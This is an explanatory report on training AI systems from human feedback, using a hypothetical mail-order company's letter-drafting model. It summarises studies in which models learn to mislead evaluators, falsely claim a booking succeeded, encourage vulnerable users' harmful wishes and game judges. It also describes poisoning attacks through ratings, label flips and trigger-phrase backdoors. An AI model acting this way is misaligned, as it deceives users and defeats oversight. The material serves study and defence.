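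The team then asked people to judge 250 outputs from each model before and after training. For the story questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer and could consult the story, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements. The false-approval rates below cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

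| Task and reward | Change in approval rate | False approvals before | False approvals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved more of the models' answers, although the answers were barely more accurate. Evaluators spent about as long on the new outputs as on the old ones. The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

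A later review of the code casts doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model could seldom work out the right answer. The reward models received no story at all, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible.

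Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full story and using a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and no longer fell as the reward rose. When they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The shortened stories therefore explain why the model failed to learn the right answers, but they can't be the only cause of the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the other two models. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

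Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that such truncation is common in training software and that they had withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long text either.

The human evaluations still show that people found the trained models' wrong answers more convincing. But they are weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect, because neither the model nor the reward model had the information to tell right answers from wrong ones. The mail-order company creates similar conditions if it doesn't give the model the current refund rules and its clerks have no time to look them up. Giving the rules to both would make the right answer a more reliable way to earn approval.

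More recent experiments also show that approval and accuracy can diverge. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a set of marketplace tasks, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured, including empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead.

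In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested a method close to training on approved letters. Two small models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people compared two versions of each text, and the models trained on the version the majority preferred. Harmful or misleading content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and measure, although the models were instructed to stay truthful.

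El and Zou found a strong positive correlation between the gain in approval and the increase in such content in eight of ten cases. But the increases were often small in absolute terms, and some results didn't fit the pattern. One model, Qwen, misrepresented the product in 0.91% of its sales pitches before training and 1.43% after, but the simulated customers hardly preferred the new pitches. The other, Llama, became more popular on social media while its disinformation rate fell from 7.8% to 6.6%. In the only check with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. Training for approval thus often makes text more misleading, but the size of the effect varies between models and tasks.

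### Targeting the users who are easiest to please

A model with information about who will judge its answer can learn to treat people differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used repeated rounds of KTO, a method for learning from single ratings.

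In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error. After a few rounds, the model began to claim that it had made the booking. It also sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip.

In another scenario, users asked for support with harmful wishes, such as returning to drug use. Most rated the model higher for sensible advice, but a few preferred encouragement, and background notes described these few as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while still giving appropriate advice to everyone else. At that rate, a random sample of 50 conversations would include none of these users about a third of the time, so a company could easily miss the problem.

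The team tried two main remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into each round of training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before training often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every scenario. In the booking scenario, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model instead learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder to detect.

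Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as the original, and there was no difference when only 2% of users were easily influenced. The safety examples improved some benchmark scores but didn't make the model much safer with easily influenced users.

These experiments used no real users, and Williams and colleagues call one of their scenarios unrealistic. They argue that a small group of similar users is enough to produce the effect in a real deployment. The same behaviour emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The result applies less directly to paid annotators, because a model usually has no information about who will review its answer. The mail-order company can withhold that information by storing each clerk's code in the log but never passing it to the model. If the model received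 the codes, it could learn which clerks approve almost anything.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) followed up on this work with a newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Simulated users asked about delusional ideas, and the reward favoured agreeing with users who trusted AI but giving sceptical users sensible answers. The model learned to treat the two groups differently through reinforcement learning, but its written reasoning rarely explained why it agreed with some users and not others.

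The team also tried to raise the reward without changing the model's weights. A second language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions and kept changes that scored better. The resulting instructions often described the flattery strategy openly, and deleting those passages reduced the flattery. The mail-order company could use the same method to see what its approval reward encourages before training on it. But in most of these runs the team explicitly asked the second model to look for loopholes, and in the main tests the model that deleted the passages knew which behaviour to remove.

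In another of their experiments, a model had to solve a word puzzle and list possible flaws in its answer. An LLM judge read both and scored the answer. During optimisation, the model's criticism became less honest because admitted flaws lowered its score. A clerk who overrides every draft that mentions a doubt would create the same incentive. The company can avoid this by not counting a blank or a stated doubt as a failure when the model lacked the information.

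### Repeated retraining

Errors can also accumulate over many rounds without any attempt to persuade reviewers. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this with records from about 31,000 intensive-care stays and a model that predicted which patients would die. The simulation assumed that if doctors trusted a false prediction of death, they would give the patient only comfort care and the patient would die. The next model would then learn from a record in which the prediction had come true.

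A simplified calculation shows how the error can grow. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die regardless, and the model wrongly predicts death for 180 (20%) of the other 900. If doctors follow every prediction, the records show 280 deaths. Suppose the next model learns these records perfectly, and its makers again accept false alarms for 20% of the recorded survivors. It will flag the same kinds of patients as before plus 144 others, so its true false-alarm rate is 324 in 900, or 36%. After another round, the rate is 49%.

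In the simulation, when predictions affected the records, a model that was never updated performed better than one updated every year. Otherwise, yearly updates worked better. False alarms increased over time, though more slowly when doctors followed fewer predictions. AUC, a common measure, stayed stable and so didn't show the increase. It is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who dies than to a random survivor.

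Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) examined what slows the process in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. They mostly assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a wrong label. At the mail-order company, 85% of hard errors and 10% of easy ones become wrong labels, so the worst case is fairly realistic only for hard errors.

Keeping the original data from before the model's release helped. Frequent updates did no more harm than rare ones if the team kept all old data, but they did more harm if the team trained only on recent data. Simpler models also deteriorated less because they were less able to memorise wrong labels. Methods that look for suspicious labels did poorly, and on one dataset none found the model's own errors better than chance. In the hospital simulation, the most effective remedy was to leave out every new case in which the model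 had predicted death. Leaving out unconfirmed approvals would be a milder version of this.

Human correction helped more than expected. When people corrected a random half of the model's false alarms, it deteriorated less than a model that had started with half as many false alarms. But clerks mostly catch the easy errors rather than a random sample, so the benefit may be smaller for a company's hard errors.

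*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) analyses when such a loop remains stable. The main condition is that the model reproduces the proportions in its training data. If 60% of the letters give one deadline and 40% another, a model that reproduces this mix keeps the bias at 60%, whereas one that always picks the more common deadline raises it to 100%. If each round of training adds at most δ to the bias, then:

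total added bias ≤ δ × (m + k) / m

Here m is the number of new examples from people in each round, and k is the number from the model. If the company counts its 87 overrides as human examples and its 913 approvals as the model's, the limit is 11.5δ. When overrides fall to 40, the limit rises to 25δ. These are upper limits, not forecasts, but they show that the guarantee weakens as clerks change fewer drafts. The figures are also optimistic, because an edited draft isn't an independent human example.

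### When missed errors come back

This kind of loop can correct itself if missed errors later show up as complaints, returns or failed outcomes. Suppose a letter promises a 30-day refund period when the real limit is 14 days. A customer who returns a kettle on day 20 will not get a refund and will probably complain. The company can then relabel the letter as wrong, even though a clerk had approved it.

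This works only if someone notices the error, reports it, and connects it with the letter. If the letter makes the opposite mistake and says 14 days when the real limit is 30, a customer with an unwanted kettle on day 20 may just keep it, and nobody learns of the error. Customers are also unlikely to complain about errors in their favour, such as an excessive refund, though the company may find these in its accounts.

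The number of errors that come back matters too. Clerks catch 15% of hard errors. If a share s of the missed ones comes back and the company relabels them, the share of hard errors labelled as wrong is:

0.15 + 0.85 × s

This exceeds one half only when s is above 41%. Below that, most of the labels on hard errors still mark them as good. The company can do much better if it follows each confirmed complaint with a search for all letters containing the same mistake. One customer's complaint about the 30-day promise can then lead to corrected labels for every letter that contains it.

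The outcome must also be independent of the model's error. In the hospital simulation, waiting for the outcome doesn't help, because the false prediction causes the death that seems to confirm it. A letter with the wrong deadline doesn't change the company's refund policy, so the company can still find out what the letter should have said.

A correct prediction can also look wrong after someone acts on it. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes how retraining distorts a risk score that people already act on. Suppose the mail-order company's model correctly warns that a customer will leave unless the company replaces the kettle quickly. The company sends a new kettle and the customer stays, so the warning looks like a false alarm in the log. Training on that outcome would teach the model to stop giving a useful warning.

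Later feedback can be better than an immediate reaction when outcomes are informative. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators judged an AI consultant's advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences. Models trained on these judgments served users' interests better than models trained on immediate feedback, and satisfaction remained high, both in simulations of three kinds of consultation and in experiments with people. *RLHS* cautions that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

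The mail-order company can observe real consequences, but it has to wait for them. If it retrains the model every month and a refund dispute takes six weeks to surface, the model will already have trained on the letter as an example of good work. The company can keep such letters out of training until the refund period has passed, or remove the wrong ones later and retrain from an earlier version of the model.

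## Deliberate manipulation of feedback

The errors described so far arise without anyone intending them, but people can also use feedback to change a model on purpose. Suppose a reseller who often returns goods late wants the mail-order company's letters to promise a 30-day refund period instead of the real 14 days. The options depend on who is attacking:

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Example |
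|---|---|---|
| One customer | Their own requests and ratings | The reseller gives a thumbs-up to every letter that promises 30 days |
| An organised group | The number of such ratings | The reseller's friends open hundreds of accounts and do the same |
| A clerk or contractor | Labels and corrected texts, which the company trusts by default | A bribed clerk changes "14 days" to "30 days" |

The customer has the least power, because a rating can only make the model more or less likely to repeat something it has written, while the clerk can write the wrong answer directly.

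### Spam reports and Tay

Group attacks on feedback are well documented for email. Gmail's filter learns partly from users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam", as Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen of Google explain in *The War Against Spam*. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Bursztein reports at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to mislead the filter by marking masses of spam as "not spam". He doesn't say whether any of them worked. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make another learning filter, SpamBayes, useless.

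Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a more famous case but reveals less about training. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and shut it down 16 hours later because it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) quotes Microsoft as saying it built Tay using public data, AI and material by staff who included improvisational comedians. Microsoft also promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

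BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* found that many of Tay's worst posts came from a "repeat after me" game, which users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan helped to exploit. Repeating a user's words requires no learning. Other posts, such as an answer that the Holocaust "was made up", were not repetitions, but Microsoft didn't explain how conversations affected Tay's later answers. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the case as "Tay Poisoning". The public evidence shows that a group can make a chatbot misbehave within hours, but not that the group's messages changed the underlying model.

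### What one user's ratings can do

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single user could change a model with ratings alone. The attacker writes requests that lead the model to sometimes give a correct answer and sometimes a false one the attacker has chosen, then rates the false answers up and the correct ones down. When the company trains on these ratings, the model may also give the false answer to people who ask an ordinary question.

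The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and the team checked the results with Qwen 2.5-7B. They trained with KTO on 2,000 rated answers, of which 10% came from the simulated attacker and the rest from an ordinary feedback dataset. They then tested the model with two-option and open-ended questions.

| What the attacker planted | False option chosen | False answers to open questions |
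|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented animals | 51% or 65%, depending on the attacker's requests (5% before) | No lasting effect |
| Fake financial news | 81% (34% before) | No lasting effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The insecure code did not check that a program was connected to the genuine website. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed in any of these experiments, so a company that relied on such a test would not notice the attack.

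A model that guessed at random would choose the false option half the time, so at 51% and 53% the model no longer favoured the right answer but had not come to prefer the false one. On open questions, the false facts had little effect until the attack was very large. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, false statements appeared in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has, such as writing careless code, than to make it accept a new fact. Giving an outdated refund period, as some of the mail-order company's drafts already do, would be that kind of habit.

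The training method may also matter. With DPO, the team reports only 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open ones. The team calls these results comparable to those from KTO, but they are much weaker.

In a separate experiment, the attacker could put examples directly into the training data, as an insider or intruder might but an ordinary user could not. At the same 10% share, the model then chose the false option 97% of the time and gave the false answer to 93% of open questions. Its general score fell from 63.2% to 62.9%.

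The team tested whether GPT-5 responds to such requests in the way the attack requires, and it produced the false statement in 43% of trials. But they did not attack any commercial product, and they could not train GPT-5 on the ratings or test whatever safeguards its maker uses.

### Why honest feedback may not dilute an attack

Thousands of honest ratings may not drown out a few hundred false ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that dilution gave little protection against a related attack. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean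 text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

A likely reason is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the lesson. Ratings can work the same way. Ten thousand honest ratings of letters about delivery times can't correct a false lesson about the refund period for coffee machines.

The pretraining result doesn't carry over directly to ratings. The attackers in those experiments wrote the poisoned documents themselves, whereas a user can only rate what the model writes. Honest users also never type a trigger phrase, but they do ask about refunds, and their ratings may contradict the attacker's. In one of the experiments, further training on clean text also weakened the hidden behaviour.

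Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, which is closer to a company's situation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But in this test, too, the attackers wrote the answers the model was trained on.

The most direct evidence on manipulated ratings comes from Hillel and colleagues' experiment with fake financial news. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false option 73% of the time. The test used two-option questions, so it doesn't show that so few ratings would change ordinary letters.

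Honest ratings may also be too few to dilute an attacker's ratings much. If the mail-order company sends 100,000 letters and customers rate 0.6% of them, the rate Nam and colleagues found among Google's developers, it gets 600 ratings. An attacker who adds 100 more supplies a seventh of the total.

### Defences against false ratings

The company can limit how many ratings it uses from each account. Bursztein recommends either this or giving less weight to each additional report from the same user. With a limit of five, the reseller needs 20 accounts to place 100 ratings. But Bursztein notes that such limits have created a black market in accounts. Taylor and colleagues describe spammers who opened thousands of Gmail accounts by getting people to solve the tests meant to keep programs out. A shop could accept ratings only from customers who have paid for an order, which would make each account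 more expensive.

Another defence is to weight ratings by the user's track record. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested this at Meta on a model that learned to recognise offensive messages. Half of the simulated users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The defence trained models on part of the data and compared their predictions with the remaining labels. It dropped users whose labels differed from the predictions too often, and dropped individual suspicious labels from everyone else.

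The last column shows a different kind of troll, who sent only offensive messages that were hard to recognise and marked them all as safe.

| Treatment of labels | Error rate with ordinary trolls | Error rate with trolls who sent only hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every label | 31% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users and labels | 12% | 28% |
| Drop all false labels, using the true answers | 8% | 5% |

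Track records helped a great deal against ordinary trolls, but against the other kind of troll they were worse than no defence. Ju and colleagues suspect this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages. A reseller who rates only letters about an unusual type of refund could benefit from the same gap. The method can also penalise users who are right, because if most customers like the promise of 30 days, the few who mark it as wrong will look unreliable.

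The team also tested the approach on 527 real messages from people chatting with Meta's BlenderBot 3. Judging each message alongside the same user's other messages identified bad ones better than judging each message alone. The test measured only detection, so it doesn't show how much a model trained on the remaining messages would improve.

The company can also filter out conversations in which the customer's request dictates the answer. This filter targets the method of Hillel and colleagues, in which the attacker supplies the false statement. They trained on the ratings without such a filter, so their results don't show how much it would help. The filter would discard some honest conversations, such as when a customer quotes an earlier letter and asks whether it is correct. It would also miss an attacker who asks ordinary questions and waits for the model to make the desired mistake by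 itself.

Comparing ratings with trusted labels can catch this patient attacker. The company could ask clerks to judge a sample of the letters that got a thumbs-up, without showing them the ratings. But if 100 of 10,100 ratings are false, a random sample of 50 will include none of them about 60% of the time. Sampling by topic works better, especially if one kind of letter suddenly gets many more ratings than usual.

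If the company waits before training on the ratings, it has time to notice such surges, close fake accounts and learn of refund disputes. An attacker who spreads the ratings over months may still go unnoticed. Some products can't wait. Taylor and colleagues explain that a spam campaign can change every hour, so an email filter has to learn quickly. Cursor's five-hour training cycle also leaves little time for an investigation. A shop can wait because its refund rules change slowly.

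Meta kept adversarial examples in the training data for its heart experiment, although *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes user feedback as "occasionally adversarial". The separate safety reward may stop a model from learning to produce abuse, but it would probably not penalise a polite letter that states the wrong refund period.

### Reviewers who falsify labels

If a company trains only on checked corrections, a customer's rating no longer changes the model directly. But the company then depends more on its reviewers, and a dishonest reviewer has nearly the same power as the attacker with access to the training data. Souly and colleagues point out that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though there is less research on how feasible this is.

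A reviewer may not need to write false text to manipulate training. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) considers an attacker who can only swap which of two answers counts as better, and presents a way to find a smaller set of swaps that would train the same reward model as a larger set. *SAFER* (2025) cites attacks that manipulated models by swapping just 0.3% of the labels, or 30 in a set of 10,000 pairs. Estimates of how many false labels an attack needs vary. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early attack that its developers thought might need an impractical number, and later work suggesting that better-chosen labels could be more effective.

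Random mistakes partly cancel out in training, but an attacker can choose swaps that all push the model in the same direction. These swaps can be hard to detect. In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a paper on image generators, statistical screening set to flag 5% of clean pairs caught at most 8.6% of poisoned ones, compared with the 5% that random flagging would have caught.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, therefore don't try to identify false labels. Their method calculates how far training would shift if someone swapped a pair's label, and removes the pairs with the highest scores. The score is the same whichever answer carries the better label, so an attacker can't lower it by swapping. If the company assumes at most K swaps among N pairs, the swaps that survive can shift the average training step by no more than:

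K × δ / (N − K)

Here δ is the highest score among the remaining pairs. Suppose the company has 1,000 pairs and assumes at most ten swaps. If the ten highest scores are 1 and the next is 0.4, the limit is 10 × 0.4 / 990, or about 0.004. If the company didn't remove the ten highest-scoring pairs, ten swaps could shift the step by 10 × 1 / 1,000, or 0.01.

The company has to guess K, and it loses ten useful pairs even if nobody has attacked. Yang and colleagues prove their limits for models much simpler than a language model, and their tests on small neural networks are preliminary. A limit on how far training shifts the model also doesn't limit the harm an error can do. Changing "14 days" to "30 days" may shift the model only slightly but still lead to many wrong refunds.

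The second reviewer from the curation process can catch false corrections if they check them against the written policy and aren't working with the attacker. But if the company checks only a random tenth of corrections, there is a 35% chance that a clerk who submits ten false ones will have none of them checked. The company could check every correction that changes a deadline or an amount of money and spot-check the rest.

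The documented attacks on deployed systems mostly involve other kinds of AI. Besides the Gmail attempts and Tay, MITRE ATLAS lists an incident in which someone flooded the malware-sharing service VirusTotal with altered copies of one ransomware program. Some copies counted as ransomware even though they could not run. The research on false ratings and preference labels consists of experiments and proofs, and documents no case of someone corrupting a released language model this way. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attack could leave a model's general test scores unchanged and a company might never discover it.

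## Checks between the feedback and the released model

False ratings, falsified corrections and honest mistakes can all get past the filters on the training data. A company therefore also needs to check the trained model, both before and after customers receive its letters. At the mail-order company, a full set of checks would run in this order:

| Check | What it can catch or stop | What gets past it |
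|---|---|---|
| Approval of the training set | Corrected letters that still promise the old refund period | Correct examples that together teach a wrong rule |
| Gold set | A higher error rate on ordinary requests | Errors in kinds of letter that the set lacks |
| Regression tests | A lost skill, or the return of an old mistake | A mistake nobody has thought of |
| Trial on copied traffic | Crashes, delays and sudden changes in wording | Anything that depends on the customer's reaction |
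| Small A/B test | Letters that customers or clerks dislike | Errors they don't notice, and rare ones |
| Gradual release | Problems too rare for the small test | Harm that takes longer to appear than the release does |
| Rollback | Further harm from a known fault | Letters the company has already sent |

### Approving the training set

One person should sign off the final set of examples. Before that, a program can count the examples from each clerk and on each topic, and list every deadline and amount of money in the corrected letters. The list makes a leftover "30 days" easy to spot, and the counts show when a clerk suddenly supplies a third of the refund corrections. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, asks manufacturers similar questions in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), such as what prevents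 someone from maliciously adding or deleting training data.

Reading the training examples doesn't show their combined effect, which only a test of the trained model can reveal. Each example can be correct, yet the trained model may stop asking customers to return expensive coffee machines.

### The gold set

To build a gold set, experts use the customer's message, the order record and the current rules to decide what each letter should say. They can list the points the letter must get right, such as a full refund, no return and a 14-day limit, and don't need to write a perfect letter. A person or a program can then compare any version's letter with that list.

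The experts must not see a draft first, because it would influence the answer key. Schroeder and colleagues found this effect with both GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Llama scored 0.44 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Using another model's labels as the answer key can also be a problem. Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, perhaps because the two models share tendencies that people don't have. High agreement between the experts doesn't prove that the set is sound, since showing them all the same suggestion also makes them agree more.

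The gold set must stay out of training, or the model can memorise the answers and its score will no longer predict how well it handles new letters. The company should also keep out near copies, such as a second letter about the same order.

Engineers can spoil a gold set by using it to choose between versions of a model, even if they never train on it. Suppose they train 20 versions that each get 10% of letters wrong, and pick the one that scores best on 500 gold letters. If the scores varied independently, luck alone would give the winner an apparent error rate of about 7.5%. Real versions make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller. The FDA recommends that developers have no access to the test data, and asks manufacturers what they will do if they use the same data repeatedly. The mail-order company could keep a second gold set and have someone outside the engineering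 team test only the final candidate on it.

A gold set also goes out of date. When the refund period falls from 30 days to 14, the old labels count correct letters as wrong and outdated ones as right. Problems with new products and new kinds of complaint are harder to notice, because the set doesn't contain them and the score stays high. The company should correct the labels on the day a rule changes and add a fresh random sample of letters every month. It then has to run the old version of the model on the new set too, because 90% on this month's letters isn't comparable with 92% on last month's.

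### Regression tests

A gold set measures average performance, which can hide the loss of a single skill. If five of 500 gold letters concern expensive machines and the new version gets all five wrong, its score falls by only one percentage point. Regression tests check such cases separately. The tests would cover the coffee machine, the Christmas return and every serious mistake the company has corrected.

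The FDA recommends comparing a new version with both the previous one and the original. Suppose the mail-order company ignores any drop of up to half a point because it could be due to chance. Twelve monthly releases could each pass that test and together lose six points. A comparison with the original would show the loss.

A failed test must also be able to block a launch. Before the sycophantic update, OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block launches. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so a model that flattered ordinary users could pass them.

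### From copied traffic to full release

In a trial on copied traffic, the software sends each customer's message to both the old and the new model, but clerks see only the old model's draft. The company can then compare thousands of drafts without risk to customers. A simple word count would reveal a change like the extra farewells in Meta's heart experiment.

The trial works less well after the first letter, because the customer then replies to the old model's letter. If the model can also issue refunds, the company has to disconnect that function during the trial to avoid paying anyone twice, so the trial can't fully test refunds.

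A small A/B test shows how customers and clerks react to the new model. The clerks shouldn't know which version wrote a draft, since their attitude to the new model could affect how they judge the draft. Small tests can easily miss rare faults. If one letter in 1,000 contains a certain error, a trial of 1,000 letters has a 37% chance of not containing it.

In a gradual release, the new version goes to, say, 5% of customers, then 25%, then everyone. The pauses between stages matter as much as the percentages. OpenAI completed its GPT-4o rollout in about a day, before the problem had become clear. The mail-order company can't wait six weeks at each stage for refund disputes, but it can keep a small random group of customers on the old version for six weeks after the full release and compare the number of disputes.

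To be able to roll back, a company must keep the old model and its instructions ready to use. OpenAI's rollback took about a day because its engineers had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

Restoring the old model doesn't correct the letters customers have already received. It also leaves the faulty version's drafts and approvals in the log, so the company needs a version number on every record to keep them out of the next training set. If the old model learned the 30-day refund period in training, restoring it may bring that period back too. This is another reason to put such rules in the model's instructions.

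### A random audit of approved drafts

None of these checks measures how many wrong drafts the clerks approve. For that, the company needs to draw approved drafts at random and have experts judge them again. The experts should see the original drafts mixed with some overridden ones, without the clerks' decisions. The number of approved drafts they need to judge is:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected share of wrong drafts, d is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. In October, about 4.4% of the approved drafts were wrong. To estimate that share within one percentage point, the experts must judge 1.96² × 0.044 × 0.956 / 0.01², or about 1,600 drafts.

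October's log has only 913 approvals, so the formula applies to a larger log collected at the same rates. If the company wants to know only about those 913, a correction for small populations reduces the sample to 584.

At two and a half minutes each, 1,600 judgements take 67 hours. A margin of error of two points needs only about 400 drafts but makes changes harder to detect. With 400 drafts from each month, the rise from 4.4% in October to 7.3% in December would be indistinguishable from chance more than half the time.

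The same audit gives the clerks' catch rate once the experts have also judged a sample of the overrides:

catch rate = justified overrides / (justified overrides + wrong approvals)

Per 1,000 drafts, 60 of the 87 overrides (69%) are justified and 40 of the 913 approvals (4.4%) are wrong. The catch rate is therefore 60 / 100, or 60%. Given the one-point margin on the 4.4%, there could be 31 to 49 wrong approvals, so the catch rate could be between 55% and 66%, even before allowing for uncertainty about the overrides.

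All of this assumes that the second judgement is right. Suppose the experts miss errors as often as the careful clerks did, 20% of the obvious ones and 70% of the hard ones. Of the 40 wrong approvals, 12 have obvious errors and 28 have hard ones, so the experts find only about 18, and the catch rate appears to be 77%. If they also reject 3% of the correct drafts, they flag another 26. The total of 44 is close to the true 40, even though most of the flagged drafts are fine.

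The FDA raises this problem for medical devices when it asks manufacturers whether errors in their reference labels are independent of the device's errors or tend to occur in the same cases. At the mail-order company, the second judges should look up the order and the written rule for every draft, which hurried clerks don't have time to do.

An audit can also improve the A/B test. The two retrained models described earlier had almost the same override rate, although one sent customers many more errors. Auditing 1,600 approvals from each model would detect this difference in errors about two times in three.

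### Who can block a release

The team that trained the model and the manager responsible for the launch date both benefit from a release, so neither should make the final decision. At the mail-order company, the head of complaints could have the power to block a release, because that person has to deal with the results of wrong letters. Before it sees any test results, the company should also write down which results would stop a release. The FDA recommends this for medical devices. Under its recommendation, if a new version misses the agreed criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change.

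Written criteria don't cover problems that nobody expected, so developers still have to decide what to do when experts are uneasy but the user metrics look good. OpenAI overruled its testers in that situation.

That launch was a mistake, but experts can be wrong too, as the study of hiring managers showed. An expert's doubt should therefore delay the release long enough to test whether the doubt is justified.

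Such a test can be quick. The uneasy experts first describe what bothers them as exactly as they can, for example that the new version's letters flatter customers. Other readers then compare 50 pairs of letters, each with one letter from the old version and one from the new in random order, and pick the more flattering letter in each pair. If the versions are equally flattering, the readers should pick the new version's letter about 25 times, and the chance that they pick it 33 or more times is less than 2%. A clear result justifies blocking the release and gives the company a new regression test. If the readers find no difference, the release can move on to its next small stage while the experts keep reading.

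An unusually high score can also justify delaying a release. Meta uses a 65% ceiling on win rates because a higher score may mean the model is exploiting the reward.

### Speed or review

Cursor's five-hour cycle keeps its training data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues argue that training on data from an older version would be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

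At that pace, people can't review each version. The 67-hour audit would span 13 releases, and a refund dispute that takes six weeks to surface would concern a version about 200 releases old. Ordinary tests also wouldn't detect a drop of 0.05 points from one version to the next, but over a month of releases such drops would add up to about seven points.

A slow update cycle leaves time for every check, but the model is trained on older behaviour. With a quarterly update, some corrections are three months old, and products or rules may have changed since. Customers also keep receiving known mistakes until the next release. A cycle of weeks, like Airbnb's, still gives people time to check samples.

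How much speed matters depends on the training method. Cursor's method needs reactions to what the current model writes. But a clerk's corrected letter remains a good example to imitate while the rules stay the same, so the mail-order company loses little by waiting a month if it puts urgent policy changes into the model's instructions. A company that needs rapid updates could set aside one version a week for human review and compare later versions with it.

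Automation makes fast cycles safer, but only against known problems:

| Task | What a program can do | What the company loses without people |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Run the gold set and regression tests on every version | Someone who notices a fault that no test covers |
| Reading letters | Use an LLM judge on every draft instead of a sample | A judgement independent of models' shared mistakes |
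| Rollback | Restore the old version when overrides rise sharply | Someone who knows that hurried clerks override less, so the alarm may not go off |

People can fill these gaps by reading a random sample of letters from each week's versions and checking the LLM judge against labels made without its help.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight and feedback loops, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. A model that handles the mail-order company's letters about broken kettles is unlikely to qualify, but one that screens its job applicants probably would.

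These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. As of December 2026, the dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as hiring and credit assessment
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices

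Systems on the market before these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

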